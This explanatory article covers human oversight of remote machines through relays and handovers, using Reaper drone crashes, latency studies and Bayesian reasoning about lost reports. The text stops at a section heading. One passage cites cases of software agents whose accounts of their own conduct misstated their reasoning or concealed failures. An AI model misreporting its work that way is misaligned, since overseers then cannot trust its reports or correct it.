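# Human oversight of autonomous systems through partial views, relays and handovers

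## What does it mean to supervise a machine through relays?

Human oversight is the supervision of a machine by at least one person, who usually has the authority to change what the machine does or to correct its effects. This definition is close to the one that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adopts for AI systems, and it also fits older machines. In the simplest case, the supervisor stands beside the machine, like a factory worker who can see a robot arm and reach its stop button. Often, though, the machine is far away, and the supervisor monitors and controls it through something else, such as a satellite, a radio aircraft, a colleague typing in a chat room or another piece of software. Anything that passes on commands or reports is a relay. A supervisor who depends on relays works under partial observability, which means receiving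 only some of the information about the machine's actions and surroundings.

Long-range military drones are a well-documented case, partly because the US Air Force investigates its crashes and publishes reports on them. Many of those reports cover the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that can stay in the air for about a day. A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground usually fly it by remote control. If communications fail, it can fly by itself to a preprogrammed area until a crew regains control, according to DVIDS's *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper fact sheet*.

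### One flight, two crews

For most of the Reaper's career, the Air Force flew it using remote split operations. A launch and recovery crew near the operation handled takeoff and landing, and a mission crew in the continental United States flew everything in between. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, the Air Force did this to deploy fewer people abroad and control many flights from one place. Houston Cantwell, a retired general quoted in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (Nieberg, 2026), said the launch and recovery crews "would deploy and just take off and land."

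For a flight over Yemen from a runway in Djibouti, the launch and recovery crew sits near the airfield in a ground control station, the equivalent of a cockpit. The crew's commands go to an antenna called the ground data terminal, which sends them directly to the aircraft by radio in the C-band, a range of microwave frequencies. This link needs a clear line of sight, so it works well around the airfield but not beyond the horizon.

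Once the aircraft is up, the launch and recovery crew passes it to the mission crew. In such a transfer, called a handover, the crew that gives up control is the losing crew and the crew that takes it is the gaining crew. Commands then take a longer route, by fibre-optic cable from the United States to Ramstein Air Base in Germany and through a satellite relay station there to the aircraft, according to Talmon's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), an account of a German lawsuit over American strikes in Yemen. The aircraft's data come back the same way. The relay is needed because the curvature of the Earth rules out a direct radio link between the United States and Yemen, as DW's *US drone war* (2025) explained when Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the base's role. On board, a modem handles the satellite signal, which uses the higher-frequency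 Ku-band.

Even a remote pilot's voice usually reaches air traffic control by relay. It travels from the control station up to the aircraft, whose radio rebroadcasts it, according to a survey of the field by Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center (Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*). A crew that loses the link therefore also loses radio contact with controllers. One pilot told Hobbs's research team about finding, after losing the link, that nobody in the control station had the controllers' phone number.

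Hours later the mission crew flies the aircraft back towards the airfield and returns control to the launch and recovery crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a Reaper lost in May 2017 records this second handover step by step. The mission crew sent its standard handover messages in a text chat room on Internet Relay Chat, an old internet system. The launch and recovery crew took control, reported that the handover was complete, set the altitude and began a checklist. That checklist requires the pilot to send the aircraft a new contingency plan (the Air Force calls it an "emergency mission"), which is the stored route and actions that the aircraft follows if commands stop arriving. Another checklist requires the pilot to switch off the satellite return signal, after which the mission crew can no longer see what the aircraft is doing.

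Launch and recovery crews at the time commonly powered down the satellite modem soon after the handover, although they could have waited until the aircraft landed. This freed the mission crew for other work, but it also meant they could not take back control of the aircraft until someone at the airfield turned the modem back on.

The Air Force is now abandoning this pattern. In July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used a satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from Creech, about 56 miles away. Until then, according to the U.S. Air Force, every take-off and landing had needed a specialised crew on the spot. OShea (2026), in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, reports that the squadron that taught manual take-off and landing flew its last C-band sorties on 22 May 2025 and now flies every phase by satellite. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) lists a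 crew in the United States controlling the entire mission as the standard arrangement. An autopilot lands the aircraft, but a crew must still monitor it for safety. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that ten people and a pallet and a half of gear can do what used to take about 55 maintainers plus control stations and antennas.

The older term is still in use. In November 2026 the Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, opened what it calls a Remote Split Operations facility in North Dakota to support missions for US Africa Command (Singsit (2026), in *GA-ASI opens new RSO facility to support AFRICOM MQ-9A missions*). Handovers also continue, because a flight of twenty hours or more will usually outlast a crew's shift. Control can pass between adjacent consoles or between continents, and Hobbs notes that a long-endurance aircraft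 may be handed over several times in one flight.

### Commanding and seeing

Each of these links has two channels, an uplink that carries commands to the aircraft and a downlink that carries its pictures and data back. The two can fail separately, with quite different results.

If the downlink fails while the uplink still works, the crew's screens turn to static, but the aircraft still receives the crew's commands. It does not start its contingency plan, because only the loss of the uplink, which the Air Force calls a lost link, triggers that plan. Air Force emergency procedures direct a crew in this position to trigger it by switching off the uplink on purpose. The crew gives up command, but it is supposed to know the plan in advance, so an aircraft following the plan is at least where people expect it to be.

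Crews can also receive data from an aircraft they cannot command, sometimes by design. In a handover style that Hobbs calls "break before you make," the station giving up control shuts off its command link before the station taking over opens its own. Both may still receive the downlink, so for several seconds or longer, two crews can monitor the aircraft but neither can command it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has said it will not accept this style for future operations in civil airspace.

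### From pilot to supervisor

Distance changes the pilot's job even when both channels work. According to Hobbs, a command sent through a nearby antenna takes around a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing. The round trip from command to visible response can take a second or more by satellite. This delay, called latency, would make it hard to fly an aircraft that needed constant manual corrections, and such an aircraft could not survive an interruption in the link. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore carry some automation, and the pilot becomes what engineers call a supervisory controller.

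The idea goes back to the American engineer Thomas Sheridan, who proposed it with William Verplank in 1978. In supervisory control a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the moment-to-moment actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise Sheridan's account as five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the machine, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. (In a list published by HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, diagnosing a problem is a separate step between monitoring and intervening.)

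The scheme fits a Reaper flight closely. Planning includes choosing the contingency plan, and teaching includes sending it to the aircraft. The supervisor needs the downlink to monitor the flight and the uplink to intervene. If both links fail, the aircraft has only what a crew planned and taught it beforehand.

A second vocabulary places the person "in," "on" or "out of" the loop, but people use these terms loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three origins of "human in the loop." In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person is there to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's responses also help to train the system. Hobbs uses the phrase in another sense, for a pilot who steers by hand.

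Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer criterion, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without them, and on the loop if the process runs anyway but they could stop or change it. Baum and Laux point to adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. This difference matters a great deal for supervision through relays, because a broken link blocks the action at level five but lets it through at level six.

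The same person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. A Reaper pilot moves between positions during a flight. Hobbs quotes a pilot who put an aircraft into a holding pattern, saw it turn the wrong way, overrode it, and had to override it again when it repeated the turn. That pilot was on the loop, but would have been out of the loop if the uplink had failed at that moment.

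In human factors research, "out of the loop" also describes people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing because they have had too little to do. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to users of AI agents who approve one prompt after another without really reading them. Either problem can occur without the other, since a pilot can be alert but unable to act during a lost link, or inattentive while the link works perfectly.

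### How much the machine decides

A remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper can hold its altitude, follow a stored route and now land itself, but people choose where it goes and what it attacks. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A software agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal in many steps and chooses most of them itself. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour by replying to some messages and declining others. If the researcher checked each action in real time, they would lose the benefit of having the agent.

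These differences limit what anyone can learn from aircraft. Software agents write accounts of their own conduct, and Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which such accounts misstated the agent's reasoning or concealed its failures. A Reaper's downlink may be late, narrow or blank, but the aircraft produces no such account. Reaper accidents are good evidence about links, handovers and stored instructions, but much weaker evidence about supervising a machine that makes its own judgements.

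### Four tests for a supervisor

What the supervisor needs is similar in all three cases. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Relays bear most directly on the first two. Long chains also raise the matters of timing and of who is answerable, which deserve separate treatment. That yields four tests, which apply to any supervisor at any given moment:

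1. Does the supervisor have the relevant information?
2. Is there time to use it?
3. Will the supervisor's command take effect?
4. Is it clear who is responsible?

Sterz and colleagues require only enough information for the person to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Time depends on the link as well as the person, so a two-second veto window is of little use when a satellite round trip takes one of those seconds. On the third test, Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options," controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. An uplink switch is a pseudo-option if the modem at the other end has no power.

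It is easier to assign responsibility on paper than to tell who holds it in a control room. One remote pilot told Hobbs's team that several people feel responsible for an unmanned aircraft, so when something goes wrong "many people run to" the control station. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control, so an organisation cannot make someone a responsible supervisor just by naming them. This point also underlies the contested standard of meaningful human control.

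One person has to pass all four tests at the same time. In a chain of relays, a mission crew may have the best picture, a launch and recovery crew the only working uplink, and a commander elsewhere the formal responsibility. Nobody is then in a position to supervise the aircraft, even though they pass all four tests between them.

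## What can a supervisor infer from a partial and delayed view?

One remote pilot told Hobbs's research team about an aircraft that kept climbing because its throttle had stuck, when it should have levelled off at about 5,000 feet. The pilot would have felt this in a cockpit, but had only digital gauges in the control station, which lagged behind the aircraft, and noticed the problem when it was already 300 feet too high. Remote pilots also cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and a camera may give them only a narrow "soda straw" view. Another pilot Hobbs mentions apparently did not know that the aircraft was flying upside down shortly before it crashed.

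Three terms help describe what these pilots could know. The hidden state is the true condition of the machine and its surroundings, such as the stuck throttle. An observation is whatever reaches the supervisor, including a gauge reading, a picture or a message. The absence of an expected message also counts. A belief is the set of probabilities the supervisor gives to the possible hidden states. The pilot might have given 95% to "levelling off normally" and 5% to "still climbing."

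Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief after an observation:

P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) ÷ P(observation)

The vertical bar means "given." P(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before the observation. P(observation | state) is how likely the observation would be if that state were true. P(observation) is the overall probability of the observation across all possible states. Dividing by it makes the revised probabilities add up to 100%.

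### A warning that passes through two relays

Suppose that a supervisor wants to know whether there are civilians in a building, and that the prior probability is 20%. An analyst watches the video. The analyst reports civilians 80% of the time when they are there and 5% of the time when they are not. (These numbers are invented.)

Of 1,000 such buildings, 200 contain civilians, and the analyst reports civilians in 160 of them. The analyst also mistakenly reports civilians in 40 of the 800 buildings without any. A supervisor who hears a report directly from the analyst should therefore give it an 80% chance of being true, since 160 of the 200 reports are correct. The analyst reports nothing for 800 buildings, and 40 of those contain civilians, so silence should lower the supervisor's estimate from 20% to 5%.

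Now suppose the analyst's report has to pass through two people. One types it into a chat room, and the other reads it there and tells the supervisor. Each independently passes on a report with probability 0.8, and neither invents one, so 64% of reports get through. The supervisor receives about 102 of the 160 correct reports and 26 of the 40 mistaken ones, so a report still raises the supervisor's belief that a building contains civilians to 80%. But the supervisor hears nothing about 872 buildings, and 98 of those contain civilians, so silence lowers the belief only to about 11%.

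More relays of the same kind continue the pattern:

| Relays | Chance of hearing a warning when civilians are present | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 26% | 80% | 16% |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 19% |

The belief after a report stays the same because the relays lose correct and mistaken reports at the same rate. A report remains 16 times as likely when civilians are present as when they are absent. Silence, however, can now mean either that the analyst reported nothing or that somebody dropped the report. Lossy relays therefore mainly weaken what a supervisor can conclude from silence. After ten relays, silence barely lowers the belief below the prior of 20%. With two relays, a supervisor who treated silence as if it came straight from the analyst would put the risk at less than half its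 true level.

One remedy is to have the analyst send a message either way. If the relays lose "none seen" as often as they lose a warning, a supervisor who receives "none seen" can lower their belief to 5%. One who receives nothing keeps their belief at 20%, but knows that a message was lost and can ask again.

The result for reports holds only if relays never invent them. If the second relay sent a false report 5% of the time when it had received nothing, hearing a report would raise the belief to only about 62%. People also reword what they pass on, as they did before the 2010 Uruzgan air strike in Afghanistan.

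### Acting on a belief

After revising a belief with Bayes' rule, a supervisor still has to decide how to act on it. A standard model for this decision is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. The model adds a set of actions, the probability that each action changes one state into another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief so as to earn the most reward over time.

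Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares. The third is its goal, which it recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probability for the fourth square rises to 74%. The robot can learn this much from not seeing the goal only because its calculation accounts for how reliable its motors and sensors are. Likewise, a supervisor needs to know how reliable the relays are to learn from not receiving a message.

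The model also shows why acting on the most likely state is not enough. In the example with the analyst, "no civilians" is the most likely state after silence, with or without relays. But a supervisor who holds back whenever the chance of civilians is above 10% would go ahead after silence from the analyst and hold back after silence through two relays.

A POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information alike, because most actions do both. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that stops to ask questions may arrive late. A drone crew that circles for a second look uses fuel and may lose sight of something else. Choosing a policy means weighing these drawbacks against the benefit of a more accurate belief.

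The method requires a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, which real supervisors rarely have. For example, a supervisor in a control room won't know that a colleague passes on exactly 80% of reports. The model is still useful for showing which numbers matter, and an organisation could estimate the share of reports passed on by sending test messages. The method is less suitable when the machine chooses what to reveal, which researchers usually model as a game between the machine and its supervisor.

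### What a relay can add

Could a sufficiently clever relay make up for the losses? A theorem called the data processing inequality says that it could not. Let X be the scene, Y the analyst's message and Z what the relay passes on, and suppose the relay knows about the scene only through the message. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Xie summarizes the inequality in lecture notes for a Duke University course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The two sides are equal only if the relay loses nothing relevant to the scene.

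Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the example, the supervisor has a prior of 20% and so starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the civilians. Listening directly to the analyst removes 0.35 bits on average, while listening through two relays removes only 0.19.

Stronger versions of the theorem limit how much information a noisy step can preserve. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) study several in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. In the usual form, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) explains, a step preserves at most a fixed fraction of the information it receives, whatever the messages are about. For the relays in the example, that fraction is no more than 0.8. The limits multiply along a chain, so ten such relays preserve at most about 11%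 of the information in the analyst's message.

The theorem is about how much information a message contains, and a busy person may not be able to extract all of it. A supervisor with ten seconds to decide may learn more from a one-line summary than from an hour of video, although the video contains more. Software that sharpens a picture can help in the same way. Neither the summary nor the sharpening adds information about the scene that was not already in the video.

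A relay with its own sensor can add information because it observes the scene itself. Examples are a radio aircraft with a camera and a person on the ground who looks at the building. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this property "More data, more info." Suppose the relay is a second analyst with a separate camera, the same error rates and independent mistakes, and no messages are lost. If both analysts report civilians, the supervisor's belief that civilians are present rises to about 98%. If neither does, it falls to about 1%. The gain would be smaller if both watched the same video, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

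### How old is the picture?

Even a perfect relay adds some delay. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) reports that the delay for a remotely piloted aircraft beyond the horizon is typically between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds in each direction. If the signal goes through a geostationary satellite, which stays about 35,800 kilometres above one point on the equator, it takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. Signal processing and ground networks add the rest.

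The distance an object moves during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. With a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1 second, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, roughly the cruising speed of a Reaper, is 25 to 100 metres ahead of its position on the pilot's screen. A command takes as long to go back, so the aircraft travels 50 to 200 metres between an event and its response, even if the pilot reacts instantly. The pilot sees the result after a third trip, 0.75 to 3 seconds after the event.

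The same delays matter less for things that move or change slowly. The slowest of these links needs two seconds for a picture and a command. In that time, a car at 20 metres per second moves 40 metres, and a person on foot moves about three. The delay could spoil the aim at a moving car, but it hardly affects a judgement about whether people live in a building.

Human relays are usually much slower than satellites. If a message takes two minutes to reach the supervisor, the car has gone 2.4 kilometres by the time it arrives. The supervisor also has to allow for other changes since the observation. Suppose that civilians have a 1% chance of entering the building each minute if it is empty, and that nobody leaves. If a ten-minute-old picture showed a 5% chance that civilians were inside, the supervisor should now put the chance at about 14%.

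Delay affects conversation too. Remote pilots told Hobbs's team that in busy airspace they wait for a gap on the radio, but their voices arrive late over the satellite link and they talk over someone else.

Newer satellites in low Earth orbit can shorten the delay because they are much closer to the ground. In December 2022 the Reaper's manufacturer and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper using these satellites. The company said early tests showed a significant reduction in latency, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). Signal processing and human relays still add delay.

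### What delay does to operators

Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, measured the effect of control delay on 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator. Each pilot flew 12 dogfights against a computer-controlled opponent, six from a high-speed start and six from a low-speed start. The simulator delayed the aircraft's response to the controls by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds, and the pilots did not know which delay was in use. Thirtyacre scored their positions near the end of each fight from 1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front).

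A round-trip delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was 0.41 lower in the high-speed fights and 0.47 lower in the low-speed fights. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground. The satellite delays that Thirtyacre gives add up to a round trip of 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, so even the shortest is longer than the 0.25 seconds that made no significant difference, and the longest is above the 1.5 seconds at which pilots had severe trouble.

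The pilots also observed less. They tended to roll past or stop short of the angle they wanted, and then had to correct. Thirtyacre describes them as stuck in a cycle of orienting, deciding and acting, with only occasional returns to observing. Latency can therefore make partial observability worse, because it takes up attention a pilot needs for the rest of the scene.

A dogfight is an extreme test, and the Reaper is not built for one. The simulated aircraft could also turn more sharply than its opponent, which helped the pilots recover from mistakes. For this reason, Thirtyacre considers the drop in the scores more meaningful than the scores themselves.

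People also have trouble with shorter delays in slower tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Ten people are too few to establish an exact threshold, which would probably differ for another task.

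The effect of delay depends heavily on the task. In *ExtremControl* (2026), an experiment with a humanoid robot that copies its operator's movements, added delay cut the share of ping-pong balls returned from 80% to 20%, but increased the time to stack cubes only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a medical guidewire under six network conditions, some with median delays of several hundred milliseconds, and reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts. A robot malfunction caused the only failure. A ping-pong ball keeps moving while the operator waits for the picture to catch up, whereas the operator can leave a cube or wire where it is.

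### From steering to waypoints

Steering through a long delay fails because the pilot overcorrects. The pilot sees the aircraft drifting left and steers right, but nothing seems to happen, so the pilot steers further right. Then both corrections take effect, the aircraft swings too far, and the pilot has to correct to the left. These swings can grow, and pilots call this pilot-induced oscillation. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, report that lags of only 50 milliseconds can contribute to it, and that a lag of a second or more makes manual control extremely difficult.

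Computers also have trouble controlling a vehicle remotely when their view is delayed. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes 180 simulated drives in which a program tried to keep a vehicle in its lane using delayed video. The program did well when the video was up to 150 milliseconds late. Between 150 and 225 milliseconds it became unstable, and beyond that it rarely finished the route. Even a quicker operator would therefore need an up-to-date view to make rapid corrections.

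People can avoid the oscillation by making a small movement, stopping, and waiting to see the result. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators of a remote arm adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy without instruction. It is reliable but slow, because every wait lasts a full round trip. A task with 20 waits takes 20 seconds longer if the round trip is one second. The strategy also requires a machine that can stop, so it doesn't work for a Reaper in flight.

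The usual solution is to automate rapid corrections on board. An autopilot keeps the wings level and holds the course using the aircraft's own sensors, without waiting for commands sent by satellite. The pilot sets a waypoint, which is a position for the aircraft to fly to. At 100 metres per second, a waypoint 30 kilometres away takes five minutes to reach, so a one-second delay in the command makes little difference. Shively and colleagues state the general rule that more automation on board reduces the demands on the link. Landing by hand requires constant corrections, which helps to explain why the Air Force kept crews beside the runway until an autopilot could land the Reaper.

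A supervisor needs at least as much information to set waypoints as to steer by hand. A pilot who sets a waypoint has to judge whether the route will still be safe several minutes later, whereas steering by hand requires an accurate picture of the next few seconds. The pilot can change the waypoint if something new appears, but only if they find out about it in time.

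## Why do aircraft crash when control passes between crews?

A supervisor needs to know the state of both the aircraft and the control station. The throttle in an ordinary cockpit always controls the same engine, but a ground control station may fly different types of aircraft on different days, and one aircraft may pass through several stations in a single flight. Each station has its own lever positions, calibrations and stored values. These settings take effect when the station takes control, even if nobody has compared them with the previous station's.

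Hobbs gives a minor example from a handover during ground checks. The station giving up control had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, but the station taking over had the brake off and the power at 80%. The engine revved up and the aircraft jumped the blocks in front of its wheels. Similar mismatches set off four crashes in flight, three of Air Force Reapers and one of a Predator B, another name for the same model. All four aircraft were remotely piloted and only partly autonomous.

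### Nogales, 2006: a camera lever becomes a fuel lever

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B drone to watch the Mexican border near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot, who worked for the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a control station at an Army airfield. This account mostly follows the *Brief of Accident* (2007) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

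The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever." On the flying console, pushing the lever forward let fuel into the engine, and moving it to the middle cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle, because that position locked the iris.

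Either console could fly the aircraft. The pilot's screen froze soon after 03:00, and the pilot decided to switch to the camera console. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and for the camera console's levers to match those on the pilot's console. Customs and Border Protection also expected an avionics technician to act as co-pilot for the switch. None of this happened. The agent left the station, and the pilot, who later described being in a "hurry," did not use the checklist. At 03:32:57 the pilot switched control with the camera console's lever still in the middle, and the fuel valve closed.

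The same pilot was on both sides of this handover, so no message could be lost between two crews. The pilot knew the engine had been running normally and assumed it would keep running, but the new console was set to stop it.

An engine-out warning appeared four seconds after the switch, but it was hard to pick out. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, the display also showed several other highlighted warnings, in no order of urgency, and every fault produced the same tone. The technician heard the tone and thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. The head-up display on the camera console did not show engine readings, because a camera operator does not need them. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and told the technician that this console had locked up too, although it was working.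 The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

Instead, the crew turned to the contingency plan, which was supposed to take the aircraft up to 15,000 feet. The technician triggered it by cutting power to the ground data terminal. This would have been a sensible response to two frozen consoles, but without an engine the aircraft could only glide. It began to follow the plan but soon sank below the antenna's line of sight.

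A satellite link should have let the crew control the aircraft beyond that point. But once the engine stopped, the aircraft shut the link down to save its battery, and its automatic ignition did not work without the link. The closed fuel valve had therefore disabled the backup link and the automatic restart as well as the engine. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or false belief defeats several safeguards at once.

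The crew was also wrong about the plan. A colleague had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet before the flight, and nobody had increased it as the aircraft moved into an area that required a higher one. Even if the engine had been working, the plan could have taken the aircraft below its reserved airspace. Air traffic controllers expected it to follow the route it had flown after earlier lost links, at 15,000 feet. They could no longer track it properly because the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude, had also lost power. When they asked the pilot where it was, the pilot did not know. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and hurt nobody.

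An instructor in the control station might have prevented the crash. The pilot had flown the older Predator A, which has no condition lever to match between consoles, for 519 hours, but the Predator B for only 27. The pilot had also not completed five training events, including handovers on the ground and in the air. A trainee official at Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot verbally, on condition that an instructor was present in the control station. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called for help by mobile phone. The instructor came over and pointed out that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the pilot could no longer control the aircraft.

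The consoles had also frozen before. A log in the station recorded 16 lockups since the previous December, including two just before this flight. After those two, the technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which the NTSB pointed out may only move the fault to the backup. The agency also found that staff had come to accept lockups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. A similar engine shutdown had happened in July 2004, when operators of a Coast Guard aircraft closely related to the Predator B switched positions and cut off its fuel, though that crew managed to restart the engine.

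Nogales was the first unmanned aircraft accident the NTSB had investigated, according to its press release (2007). The accident led to 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and Border Protection and five to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), all listed in the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007). The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to have the aircraft modified so that crews could not shut down the engine by accident and so that urgent faults produced distinct warnings. It also asked the agency to find the cause of the lockups, keep a backup pilot available, and develop a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link. Its recommendations to the FAA included requiring that transponders keep working on emergency power and that operators report safety incidents within 30 days.

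### Nevada, 2012: a throttle that works only at its ends

On 5 December 2012 a mission crew at Nellis Air Force Base took over a Reaper for a training exercise. The launch and recovery crew had flown it for almost an hour and correctly found nothing wrong with the aircraft, but they knew nothing about the station that was about to control it.

The day before, contractors had converted that station from the older MQ-1 Predator to the Reaper. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, a technician miscalibrated the pilot's throttle. Tests by General Atomics suggested that the technician had pushed the lever fully forward at steps that called for pulling it fully back. The throttle then worked correctly at its two ends, but every position in between commanded full reverse thrust.

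Three more people could have caught the mistake. The technicians' shift supervisor signed the station off without properly checking the settings. Another pilot, working alone, prepared the station two and a half hours before the crew arrived and did not complete the throttle check. The pilot who was to fly had asked for this help to gain time for planning, and skipped the configuration checklist because they assumed the station was ready.

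For about an hour the mistake had no effect, because the autopilot was holding altitude and in this mode the aircraft's software ignored the throttle. Then the pilot switched off the altitude hold to descend below some clouds and pulled the throttle back. The engine went into full reverse and the nose dropped. When the pilot turned the altitude hold on again, the aircraft flew normally. The engine went into reverse five times in about the last twelve minutes of the flight, and the crew never worked out why.

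The symptoms suggested a different cause. As the propeller changed direction, it set off a warning that the pilot, the sensor operator and an instructor in the station had never seen. The pilot followed the instructions for clearing it and turned off the altitude hold, which brought back the reverse thrust. When the nose dropped again, the pilot took an emergency step that also disabled the aircraft's protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilot then suspected the automatic speed control and switched it off.

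The pilot moved the throttle back to 96% for a gentle descent. A pilot would expect almost full forward power at that setting, but the engine gave full reverse. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 71 minutes after the handover.

The only direct sign of reverse thrust was the word "BETA" in small white letters on the head-up display. Takeoff and landing crews see it often, but mission crews rarely do. The engine display could show only forward thrust, from 0 to 100%. The pilot had 885 hours on the Reaper and was a qualified instructor, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

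### Central Command, 2015: "take it back"

On 24 November 2015 a New York Air National Guard crew was flying a Reaper in the US Central Command area, which includes the Middle East, when the aircraft's generator failed, leaving it with only battery power. Its home airfield was 80 minutes away and another was 20 minutes away, and local rules required the crew to use the nearer one. A launch and recovery crew that had not expected the aircraft would have to land it.

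The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on this crash describes how the mission crew had to arrange the handover through an operations centre whose director was unavailable at first. The director got in touch about 50 minutes after the failure, and the handover took place 27 minutes later. The battery still had enough power for a landing.

The mission crew had finished its emergency checklists and passed on the aircraft's details, and it relied on the backup crew to prepare the backup station, as procedure required. The backup crew took control at about 14,000 feet and typed "ours" in the chat room, evidently believing that its controls were ready. But the controls were set so that the throttle reversed the propeller. The investigators thought either a pin in the throttle was in the position for the older Predator or somebody had entered the wrong throttle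 settings. They could not interview the backup crew, so the report does not explain how the mistake happened.

In this case the mission crew, which had just given up control, saw the problem at once because it was still receiving the downlink. It noticed the "beta" sign, then a fall in speed to about 75 knots, then a stall warning, but could not correct any of this. The backup crew could send commands but had the wrong settings. It soon typed "take it back," but the aircraft was already out of control and had lost its link. The aircraft fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute while neither crew was in command.

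The mission crew regained control by satellite at just above 6,000 feet, but by then all three units that make controlled flight possible had failed. An instructor took over the pilot's seat and steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The backup crew then wrote that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong." A detent is a fixed stop in the throttle's travel.

### Nevada, 2016: a minimum altitude nobody had discussed

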